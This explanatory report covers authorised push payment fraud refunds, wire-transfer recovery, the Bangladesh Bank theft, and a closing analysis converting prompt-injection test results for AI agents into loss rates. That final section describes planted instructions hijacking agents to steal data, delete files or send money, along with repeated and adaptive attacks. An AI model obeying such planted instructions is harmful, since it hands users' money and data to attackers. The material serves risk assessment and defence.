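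The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) originally planned a cap of £415,000, and said in slides from March 2024 that the cap and the £100 deduction were meant to limit carelessness and reduce the cost to payment firms. It cut the cap to £85,000 shortly before the rules began. The consumer group Which? objected that this "reduces the incentive for banks and payment firms to take fraud seriously", as City AM's *UK launches world-first bank transfer fraud refund scheme* reported.

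The regulator estimated in *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) that the lower cap would still cover 99.8% of scams in full, but only 90% of their total value. Someone who loses £200,000 can count on getting back only £85,000.

Claims must also reach the bank within 13 months of the last payment. Frontier Economics cites data from Refundee, a firm that represents scam victims, suggesting that people may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam. Refundee's clients aren't a random sample, but the figure suggests that many victims of investment scams may report them too late to claim.

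### What the banks have paid

Over the first 18 months, to March 2026, banks refunded 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified for a refund, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35, and rejected 3% because the customer hadn't taken enough care. But only about 301,500 of the 438,300 claims qualified.

UK Finance's figures for all authorised push payment fraud include payments abroad and larger businesses, so they cover more of the victims who get nothing back. The share of money returned to victims rose from 56% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. It was 65% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

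Frontier Economics also found that, after the rules began, the share of losses refunded ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another. Different recording methods explain some of this, but the firms also judged customers differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer hadn't been cautious enough, while others never rejected a claim for that reason. Depending on the firm, victims were classed as vulnerable in 2% to 38% of claims.

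### Did the rules reduce fraud?

Making the receiving bank pay half was meant to change its behaviour as well as help victims. A bank that opened accounts for money mules used to lose little when another bank's customers sent money to them. After the change, each such account could cost it up to £42,500 per claim.

Many firms responded to the new liability. One that hadn't signed the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that it had led its chief executive to review the firm's fraud controls. The firm introduced new machine-learning models, held back risky payments, and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

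Across the market, monthly losses through Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, after seasonal adjustment. This is a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

The rules applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group of UK banks to compare against. The best evidence that the rules mattered is that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway, but this would hardly explain a fall of more than half at all five firms.

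UK Finance reports a much worse result from its own data, with losses rising by 19% in 2025. The two organisations date scams differently. Frontier Economics counts a scam when the victim pays, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, which can be a year or more later. In its reply to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objects that counting by payment date misses investment and romance scams that victims haven't yet discovered. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise they are being scammed.

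To compare like with like, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which had made up 80% of the value in 2023. This is a serious limitation. The finding is fairly convincing for scams that come to light quickly, but much less so for investment scams, which caused the largest losses of any type in the first half of 2026, at £126.3 million.

Later figures also raise doubts about whether the improvement lasted. Total losses rose 22% and cases 25% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Some of those losses came from old investment scams, but purchase scams alone cost £66 million in six months, compared with £118.1 million in the whole of 2025. Most buyers notice fairly soon that their goods haven't arrived, so reporting delays can't explain much of that increase.

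Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Between 2023 and 2025, annual losses from personal payments abroad rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses from payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the rules began, so they are weaker evidence of a shift.

The shift affects whether the policy was worth its cost. Banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics adds £18 million for a likely fall in scams not yet reported. If the rules also caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the policy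 was probably worthwhile, because fraud might have grown without it, but nobody has measured that growth.

Banks paid the same total in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. But the change for individual firms ranged from £14 million less to £18 million more. For one small company, the extra refunds were a heavy cost, at 2.6% of revenue.

### Do refunds make payers careless?

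If the bank will cover the loss, a customer has less reason to check who she is paying. She might even falsely claim to have been scammed. Florêncio and Herley thought such claims would make refunds on irreversible transfers unaffordable.

The UK rules come close to promising such refunds, and so far the banks have survived. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false. One reason may be that UK transfers, though hard to reverse, are easy to trace to a named account. The customer in Florêncio and Herley's argument could send money without leaving a trail. Some banks suspect that false claims have increased but say they can't prove it. False claims also seem to be growing elsewhere in payments. They made up 4.5% of fraud dollars in a survey reported in PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), about double the share a year earlier.

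The regulator sees no sign that customers have become significantly less careful, and cites the low number of claims that banks reject for lack of caution. That is weak evidence, because banks say the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. The number may be low more because of this difficulty than because customers are careful.

Public awareness is better evidence on whether refunds have made people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules, and only half of scam victims tried to get their money back. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, though this protection will weaken as more people learn about the rules.

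The objection also fits some scams better than others. Anna thought she was saving her money from a thief, so the promise of a refund could hardly have made her less careful. Someone tempted by cheap concert tickets might well take the risk if the bank will refund most of the price. The £100 deduction discourages this for small purchases, but many banks don't always apply it. The rise in purchase scams could mean that buyers are taking less care, or it could equally mean that criminals are choosing small payments that banks are less likely to stop.

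Refusing refunds has a similar drawback. If customers bear the whole loss, the bank that opens a mule's account has little financial reason to check him carefully, even though it has far more information about him than Anna does.

### How other countries divide the loss

The EU has relied mainly on warnings. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a free payee-name check on euro transfers. The new Payment Services Regulation will also entitle customers to a refund when a criminal impersonates their bank, if they report the fraud to the bank and the police and weren't grossly negligent. This would cover Anna but not a buyer of fake tickets. The refund right won't apply for some time, so there are no results to compare with the UK's.

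In Ireland, authorised push payment scams cost €74.8 million and made up more than 45% of the value of payment fraud, up from 35% in 2024, according to a central bank review described in The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. The share of people in Ireland who said that fraudsters had caught them rose from 3.9% in 2019 to over 10% in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

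Brazil tries to get the money back from the criminals. Under the return mechanism for Pix, its instant payment system, the victim complains to her bank, which asks the recipient's bank to freeze the money. If the banks confirm the fraud, they return whatever they have frozen. When the mechanism was introduced in 2021, it covered only the account that first received the money. Criminals could empty that account within minutes, so many victims got little or nothing. Brazil's central bank has since extended the mechanism to trace the money into later accounts. This comes closer to restoration than the UK scheme, but a victim whose money has left the banking system may still get nothing.

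Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses according to who failed in a duty. A bank that neglected a required safeguard, such as sending real-time alerts, pays first. If the bank met its duties but a phone company failed to block a scam text as required, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing, where a thief obtains login details through a fake website and uses them to make the payment. It doesn't cover payments that customers are tricked into making themselves, as Anna was.

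Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is designed to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent and disrupt scams, with fines of up to about A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that broke the rules, but have no automatic right to a refund. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, before the law passed. Since losses fell that much without compulsory refunds, the UK's refund rules may not explain its 21% fall.

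Involving phone companies and platforms responds to a complaint that UK banks also make. In the first half of 2026, 58% of UK cases started on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, with each accounting for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants those companies to help pay for fraud prevention. The banks would benefit, but a platform that profits from a fake investment advert may be able to stop the scam more cheaply than a bank that sees only the payment.

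In the United States, federal law generally doesn't entitle customers to a refund for transfers they were tricked into making. Since 2023, Zelle, an instant payment network owned by large banks, has required its members to refund some victims of impersonation scams, but it doesn't publish its full criteria. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Zelle's operator and three large banks in December 2024, alleging that they had failed to protect customers from fraud, but dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general sued the operator in August 2025.

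## How often can a fraudulent wire transfer be recovered?

Anna's bank got back 16% of her £6,000. Victims of large wire transfer fraud can recover a larger share, at least when the authorities take up the case. In the cases the FBI pursued in 2025, banks froze 58% of the money that criminals tried to steal, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That figure covers only a small, selected part of all fraud, and some frozen money never returns to the victim. The figure matters a lot to US companies, which have no equivalent of the UK refund scheme.

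### What a recall can do

In a recall, the bank that sent a payment asks the bank that received it to return the money. Unlike a chargeback, a recall doesn't let the sending bank pull the money out. The receiving bank can return only what is still in the account, and it usually needs its customer's consent or a legal ground for holding the money without that consent.

The main US rule is section 4-A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* gives in full. The payer can cancel a payment order before the bank accepts it, as long as the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on the notice. After acceptance, cancellation works only if the bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow it. The payer's bank generally accepts an order by sending the payment on, and the recipient's bank generally does so by paying or crediting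 the recipient. If the money has passed through several banks, each one also has to cancel its own order to the next.

The recipient's bank can agree to cancel a payment only if it was unauthorised, or if the sender paid twice, paid too much, or paid someone who wasn't entitled to the money. A company that pays a criminal instead of its supplier seems to meet the last condition, so the bank can cancel the payment, but the rule doesn't require it to. If the bank does cancel, it gains a claim against the recipient, which is worth little if the recipient has emptied the account and disappeared.

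The sender normally has to cover the bank's losses and legal costs from a late attempt to cancel a transfer, even if the attempt fails. A receiving bank also risks a claim from its own customer if it returns money that wasn't stolen. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* therefore advises victims to request a "hold harmless" letter along with the recall. The letter promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if it cooperates.

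Banks in different countries usually send these requests through SWIFT, a messaging network that carries payment instructions but not the money. Each payment now has a unique reference that banks can use to track it, and SWIFT offers a service that sends a stop request to the bank holding the payment. This can save hours of phoning each bank in the chain. But the recipient's bank still has to agree, and the reference is of little help once the recipient has withdrawn the money as cash or sent it on as a new payment.

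### The FBI's Kill Chain

Many large fraudulent wires begin with business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier, colleague or lawyer by email and redirects a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 24,768 such complaints in 2025, reporting losses of $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint.

IC3's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, tries to freeze the money through a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The victim first contacts their bank and files a complaint that includes the account details. If the case meets the FBI's criteria, the team alerts a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved, the team can ask the next bank to freeze it.

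For money sent abroad, the team works with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which asks its counterpart in the other country to intervene. According to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from ALTA, the trade association for US title insurers, this route was then open only for wires of at least $50,000 sent within the previous 72 hours, and only if a bank had already started a SWIFT recall. The FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* still refers to thresholds but doesn't state them. The FBI now tells victims to file a complaint whatever the amount.

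The domestic route had a higher success rate in 2025. The attempted theft for international cases in this table is the total minus the domestic figure:

| | Domestic | International | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,574 | 326 | 3,900 |
| Attempted theft | $833 million | $331 million | $1,164 million |
| Frozen | $507 million | $172 million | $679 million |
| Share frozen | 61% | 52% | 58% |

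These 3,900 cases are a tiny part of the roughly one million complaints that IC3 received that year. The table includes a case only if the victim noticed the fraud, complained and gave usable bank details, and the case met the criteria, so 58% is probably much higher than the rate for all fraudulent wires. Even if all $679 million had come from business email compromise, it would equal only 22% of the reported losses from that crime. The true share must be lower, because the Kill Chain also handles other frauds, including growing numbers of tech support scams and account takeovers.

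A freeze stops the recipient from spending the money, but the victim may still have to wait for a court or a foreign authority to release it. If several victims paid into the same account, they may have competing claims. FinCEN (2026) reports that its programme for money sent abroad has helped stop $1.8 billion since 2015 and recover just over $1 billion. Between January 20, 2025 and April 2026, it helped stop $268.2 million and recover $157.3 million, or 59% of the amount stopped.

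If the same ratio applied to the FBI's international cases, victims would get back about 59% of the 52% frozen, or roughly 31 cents of each dollar. This estimate is rough because the periods differ and some frozen money comes back years later, but it is a better guide to what victims receive than the 52% figure.

FinCEN says recovery is most likely when victims report a fraudulent wire to law enforcement within 72 hours. Neither FinCEN nor the FBI breaks its results down by reporting delay, so their figures don't show how much waiting an hour or a day reduces the chance of recovery. The 72 hours are best treated as a practical guideline, since the chance can fall sharply long before then.

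### A $400,000 invoice, hour by hour

Suppose a building firm owes a supplier $400,000. A criminal who has broken into the supplier's email sends the firm an invoice with new bank details, and the firm wires the money at 10 a.m. on Monday. The account belongs to a money mule, who starts splitting the payment as soon as it arrives. In this invented example, the money is in these places, in thousands of dollars:

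| Time | Mule's account | Other US accounts | Account in Hong Kong | Cash or cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11 a.m. | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday, 1 p.m. | 160 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday, 4 p.m. | 40 | 160 | 180 | 20 |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 10 | 40 | 200 | 150 |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | 0 | 10 | 40 | 350 |

At 1 p.m. on Monday, freezing only the mule's account would save 40% of the money, while freezing the other US accounts as well would save all of it. By Tuesday morning, US banks could freeze only $50,000, and recovering more would depend on the bank in Hong Kong. By Wednesday morning, all the banks together hold only $50,000, or 12.5% of the money, although the firm is still well within the 72 hours. The firm may not know about the theft until the real supplier asks about the unpaid invoice.

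Splitting the money among several accounts also makes it more work to recover, because each account may be at a different bank, and each bank has to read the request, find the money and decide whether it can hold it. The FBI has seen account takeovers in which criminals sent 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once.

Criminals don't always move that quickly. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone posing as their lawyers. The real lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success. After the Recovery Asset Team asked for a freeze, the bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

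Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the team had the account frozen. The account's owner was also a scam victim, whom criminals had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The following month, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and questioned the payment, and the sending bank recalled it. The FBI chose these cases as success stories, so they don't show what usually happens.

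### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. Some of the money never left the bank's account, some came back within days, and most of the rest disappeared into Philippine casinos. The fullest chronology is in the New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2022). Its facts are mainly allegations from Bangladesh Bank's complaint, which the court assumed were true when deciding whether the case could continue.

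The hackers had got into the bank's network by emailing its staff links to malware. On Thursday, February 4, after the office in Dhaka had closed, they used the bank's own SWIFT login to send payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh keeps its dollar reserves. The New York Fed rejected nearly all of them because they didn't name the banks that would pass the money on. The hackers added the missing details and sent the orders again. The New York Fed paid out $101 million in total, $20 million to Sri Lanka and $81 million to the Philippines.

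The orders should have looked unusual to the New York Fed. *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by The Daily Star, found that Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment instructions in the previous eight months, none to an individual. Most of the new orders were to individuals, and about 35 arrived in one day. Card issuers' software checks for sudden changes like these before approving a payment, but the New York Fed typically checked for unusual patterns the next day. The payments that went through had a valid login and the right format, so the Fed's system processed them automatically.

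Most of the other transfers failed by luck. The hackers tried to send hundreds of millions of dollars to a bank branch in the Philippines with "Jupiter" in its address. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran, and the match led staff to examine the orders more closely. About $850 million stayed in the account. The New York Fed had queried 12 of the payments on Thursday evening, but it was nearly 4 a.m. in Bangladesh, where the weekend was starting, and the hackers had sabotaged the bank's systems to block messages.

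A bank in Sri Lanka flagged the $20 million payment and returned it. The hackers had reportedly misspelled the name of the receiving organisation, according to ABA Journal's *Apparent cyberthieves used Bangladesh bank codes to get $100M*. An early Reuters report in Fortune, *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016), credited a spelling mistake with helping to stop the wider theft, but the later investigation gives the sanctions match more weight.

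The other $81 million went to four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. According to the complaint, someone had opened them nine months earlier, using fake driving licences and putting $500 in each account. More than $22 million left the accounts on Friday. RCBC put a hold on them that evening, but a senior executive had it lifted after 45 minutes.

Bangladesh Bank sent stop requests on Monday, but somebody had logged RCBC out of SWIFT, so its staff didn't see them until 9.11 a.m. on Tuesday. About $58 million, or 72% of the money, was still in the four accounts. The branch didn't enforce a hold until 3.31 p.m., by which time its staff had moved out all but $68,335.63. The Financial Express, citing Bangladesh Bank, also reports that about $58.2 million was moved after the stop requests arrived.

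A money-transfer company converted much of the money into pesos and sent it to casinos. At the time, Philippine anti-money-laundering law didn't require casinos to report suspicious transactions. Gamblers could buy chips with stolen money and exchange them for untraceable cash. They were still playing with some of the chips in March, after the local press had reported the theft.

One casino operator later returned $15 million. The other $66.4 million is still missing, according to a Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026).

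| Part of the attempted theft | Approximate amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the New York Fed didn't pay | $850 million | Stayed in the account |
| Payment to Sri Lanka | $20 million | Returned within days |
| Payments to the Philippines, recovered | $15 million | Returned by a casino operator |
| Payments to the Philippines, not recovered | $66 million | Lost |

Bangladesh therefore got back about 35% of the $101 million that left its account. A Philippine court convicted the manager of the RCBC branch, and the country's central bank fined RCBC 1 billion pesos, but neither recovered the missing money. Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit against RCBC was still pending in April 2026, as a sealing order in the New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) shows. On November 25, 2026, police in Bangladesh missed the deadline for their investigation report for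 the hundredth time, and the new deadline is December 30.

### What recovery depends on

The payments to Sri Lanka and the Philippines came from the same account and the same hackers, so the outcomes differed mainly because of what happened at the receiving end. Recovery can fail if notice comes late, if investigators can no longer trace the money, or if no one can reach a bank or other intermediary with the authority to freeze it.

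Most of the money in the Philippine case was still at RCBC on Tuesday morning, so the request did not come too late to recover it. RCBC also had the authority to hold the money, as it had done on Friday. If the allegations are true, the recovery failed because the people who received the request were helping to move the money. Once the money was converted to casino chips and cash, it was much harder to trace, and a faster message to RCBC would no longer have helped. With cryptocurrency, by contrast, investigators may be able to see where the money is but find no one who can freeze it.

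Banks can make some of these arrangements before a theft. The FBI's team has contacts at receiving banks, and after the Bangladesh Bank theft the New York Fed set up a 24-hour emergency hotline for about 250 account holders, most of them central banks. They can now report a theft by phone even if hackers have disabled their SWIFT systems. The hotline doesn't help the New York Fed reach an account holder whose offices are closed, such as Bangladesh Bank at 4 a.m. on a Friday.

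## Can prompt-injection test results be turned into a loss rate?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes test results with each release. In one test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.1% of planted instructions worked. This attack-success rate, equal to 10 basis points, isn't directly comparable to the 6.4 basis points that the world's card systems lost to fraud in 2024, because it is a share of attacks, while the card figure is a share of all spending. Every task in the test contains an attack, whereas most real web pages and emails contain none. The success rate also counts a harmless attack the same as one that empties a bank account.

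### From attacks to basis points

A success rate becomes a loss rate once someone supplies the missing quantities:

Expected loss per task = share of tasks attacked × attack-success rate × harm per success × (1 − share recovered)

Loss rate = expected loss per task ÷ value handled per task

Suppose a shopping agent handles $50 per task. One task in 10,000 contains an attack, 2% of attacks succeed, each successful attack costs $500, and nobody recovers any of the money. All these numbers are invented.

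Expected loss per task: 0.0001 × 0.02 × $500 = $0.001

Loss rate: $0.001 ÷ $50 = 0.00002 = 0.2 basis points

That is about a thirtieth of the card fraud rate. The result changes a great deal if attackers become more active or if someone can get the money back:

| Tasks attacked | Share recovered | Loss per task | Loss rate, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 0.1 cents | 0.2 |
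| 1 in 100 | None | 10 cents | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 cent | 2 |

The agent is equally easy to fool in all three cases. If no money were recovered, its loss rate would match the card fraud rate when attackers reached about one task in 310.

"Recovered" here doesn't include reimbursement, and recovery is possible for some agent actions and not for others.

In the example, the harm is ten times the value of the task. The loss from a fraudulent card payment can't exceed the amount of the payment, but the harm from a hijacked agent depends on what the agent can reach. An agent sent to buy a $50 kettle may also have access to the user's email and other accounts. For an agent that summarises email or writes code, there may be no payment to divide by, so loss per task is a more sensible measure than basis points.

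### Attackers respond to success rates

The formula treats the share of tasks attacked as fixed, but criminals attack more when attacks pay. Suppose it costs a criminal $1,000 to plant an instruction where 10,000 agents will read it, and he makes $100 from each agent that obeys. At a 2% success rate, 200 agents obey and he collects $20,000. At 0.05%, five obey and he collects $500, so he loses $500 overall.

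A more resistant agent can therefore reduce losses both by defeating individual attacks and by making this kind of crime unprofitable. But if people give agents access to more money, criminals gain more from each successful attack, and they may attempt many more attacks even if the success rate stays the same.

Reaching more agents can take very little effort. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every vulnerable agent that summarises it.

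There is little public evidence on real attacks. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) reported that the company had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". By August 2026, criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). That month, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, again put prompt injection at the top of its list for language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) noted that there had been few incidents. A low count could mean that attacks are rare, that they usually fail, or that victims don't notice them.

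### Success rates in late 2026

The most widely used comparison comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept about 1,800 attacks that had worked well across several models, then tried them on newer models doing coding, general tool use and computer use (operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard). The planted instructions call for serious actions, such as stealing data, deleting files or sending money.

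| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

The two GPT results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their injection-specific protections, so the table may understate Claude's lead. Anthropic reports that most other companies' models failed between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts.

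All these attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks but still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack by trial and error. Gray Swan trains Shade against older Claude models on the same scenarios it later uses for the test. Anthropic's browser test uses fixed attacks, which the company first developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

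The results for Fable 5.1 depend heavily on the setting and the attacker. "Safeguards" in this table are probes that check incoming material for planted instructions. In the browser test, they also include a filter that can block dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with any success, off | Scenarios with any success, on |
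|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, fixed attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The poor coding results come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that a separate filter suspects of involving hacking. Every success by the stronger Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may have had easier requests, since the filter had removed the ones that looked most like hacking. The loss formula should use the combined rate, because either model may answer a user's request.

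In OpenAI's internal test, which uses its own automated attacker, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions. The other 0.21% worked, compared with 3.77% for the previous model. Quoting only the 0.21% would make Astra look about 40 times safer than quoting Gray Swan's 8.5%, though much of the difference comes from Gray Swan allowing 15 attempts.

Outside researchers have found weaknesses that the companies' averages don't show. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported that one researcher got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by having it summarise a web page. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only test with successful attacks on Google's Gemini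 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding such attacks.

The detailed figures here are from September, and models change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

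### What repeated attempts do to the figure

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance *x* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ

In the Gray Swan test, five of 7,124 attempts (0.07%) on Fable 5.1 succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts a 0.7% chance of a success within ten attempts and about 1.05% within 15, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured.

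Treating attempts as independent works badly for the coding test. At 9.26% per attempt, 200 attempts should have broken every scenario, yet nine of the 40 were never broken. The attempts weren't independent, because some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern in computer use. According to VentureBeat, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

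If a criminal sends someone 15 emails and an agent reads each in a separate task, the loss can be calculated using either 15 attacked tasks and the single-attempt rate, or one attacked person and the 15-attempt rate. Applying the 15-attempt rate to each task would count the repetition twice.

Anthropic calls its Shade tests deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and someone who tries 200 times risks detection. These are fair reasons not to read 56.87% as a forecast. But an attacker can practise on his own copy of a public product, where nobody is likely to notice the failures, and then use only the attack that worked.

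Adding more attacks doesn't necessarily make a test more reliable. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) says a large collection can consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes, and describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. New attacks can also change a model's score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The rate for the same model was 4.8% in Anthropic's September results, which included 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios.

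With safeguards on, none of 1,100 prompt-injection attempts in a browser succeeded against Fable 5.1. Even if the attempts had been independent, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.27%. They covered only 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, so the result is weaker evidence than 1,100 independent attempts would be.

### Is 99% a failing grade?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). It said it aimed to find attacks quickly and "materially reduce real-world risk over time". Its agent asks the user to confirm sensitive steps such as a purchase.

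Many security engineers hold a stricter view, associated with the programmer Simon Willison, that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade. They reason that an attacker will look for the 1% that work and use those, rather than pick attacks at random. Engineers are also used to flaws they can remove completely. For example, if a website's database software keeps commands separate from what visitors type, a whole class of attacks stops working, however often someone tries.

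Language models have no such separation. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, called the technology "probabilistic, opaque, and easy to steer in subtle ways". He accepts that testing can catch obvious failures, but wants much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

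Better models have made the stricter view harder to defend as a prediction. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny in July as describing Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Cherny was promoting his own company's model, but the independent Gray Swan results also show large improvements. However, the stronger Shade later succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, with or without safeguards. In payments, where losing a few basis points is normal, the trade press hasn't treated a low attack success rate as good enough either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% rate against an adaptive attacker as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

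OpenAI's comparison with scams is good evidence that people will keep using a system that has some fraud, but it doesn't show that the losses will be small. Banks handle scams worse than any other kind of payment fraud. The average loss is large, and little of the money is recovered.

The 99% rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how much damage a successful attack does. Suppose attackers reach one task in 10,000 and succeed 0.1% of the time, so one task in ten million goes wrong. If each success costs $500, the expected loss is 0.005 cents per task, which almost any business would accept. If the agent can approve company payments and a success costs $10 million, the expected loss is $1 per task, but few businesses could treat even one such loss as routine. An average also doesn't show whether losses come one at a time or all at once.

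The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to assume they can't eliminate prompt injection and to limit the damage a successful attack can do. In the shopping example, a spending cap that cut the harm from $500 to $100 would reduce the loss rate from 20 basis points to 4, even if the agent remained just as easy to fool. This advice is useful whichever side is right about success rates, and a company can follow it without knowing how often attackers will strike.

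### The missing numbers

Companies publish attack success rates because they can measure them in a laboratory, though even these had gaps until recently. In a comparison from around June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Nobody publishes the other main inputs to a loss rate for deployed agents: how often real attacks occur, how much harm each successful attack does, and how much of the loss is recovered.

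AI companies may be able to estimate how often attacks occur, since Anthropic and OpenAI both run automated checks for planted instructions in their products. But if attacks are rare, a raw count of alerts would be too high because most alerts would be false, as they are for card fraud. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack and the check wrongly flags 0.1% of clean tasks, there will be about ten false alarms for each real attack. Someone would have to review a sample of the alerts to estimate how many are real.

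Harm is harder to measure because a user whose agent has leaked an email may never find out, whereas a cardholder can find a strange charge on a statement. Anthropic found that all the successful attacks in its browser test were in low-severity scenarios, but its testers chose those scenarios, so the result doesn't show what criminals would do with real accounts.

Without these numbers, the range of possible loss rates is very wide. In the shopping example, with the harm still at $500 and no recovery, the loss is 0.01 basis points if one task in 10,000 is attacked and 0.1% of attacks succeed. If one task in 100 is attacked and 12.8% of attacks succeed, the loss is 128 basis points, about 20 times the worldwide card fraud rate. Both success rates are September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1.

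## Is a purchase by a hijacked agent protected like card fraud?

When a thief uses a stolen card number, the cardholder normally gets the money back, and the issuer and the shop are left to settle who pays. A purchase by a hijacked agent is harder to classify, because the customer gave the agent access to the card. Suppose Maya asks an agent to buy the manufacturer's own ink for her Model 240 printer and to spend no more than $100. It could go wrong in several ways:

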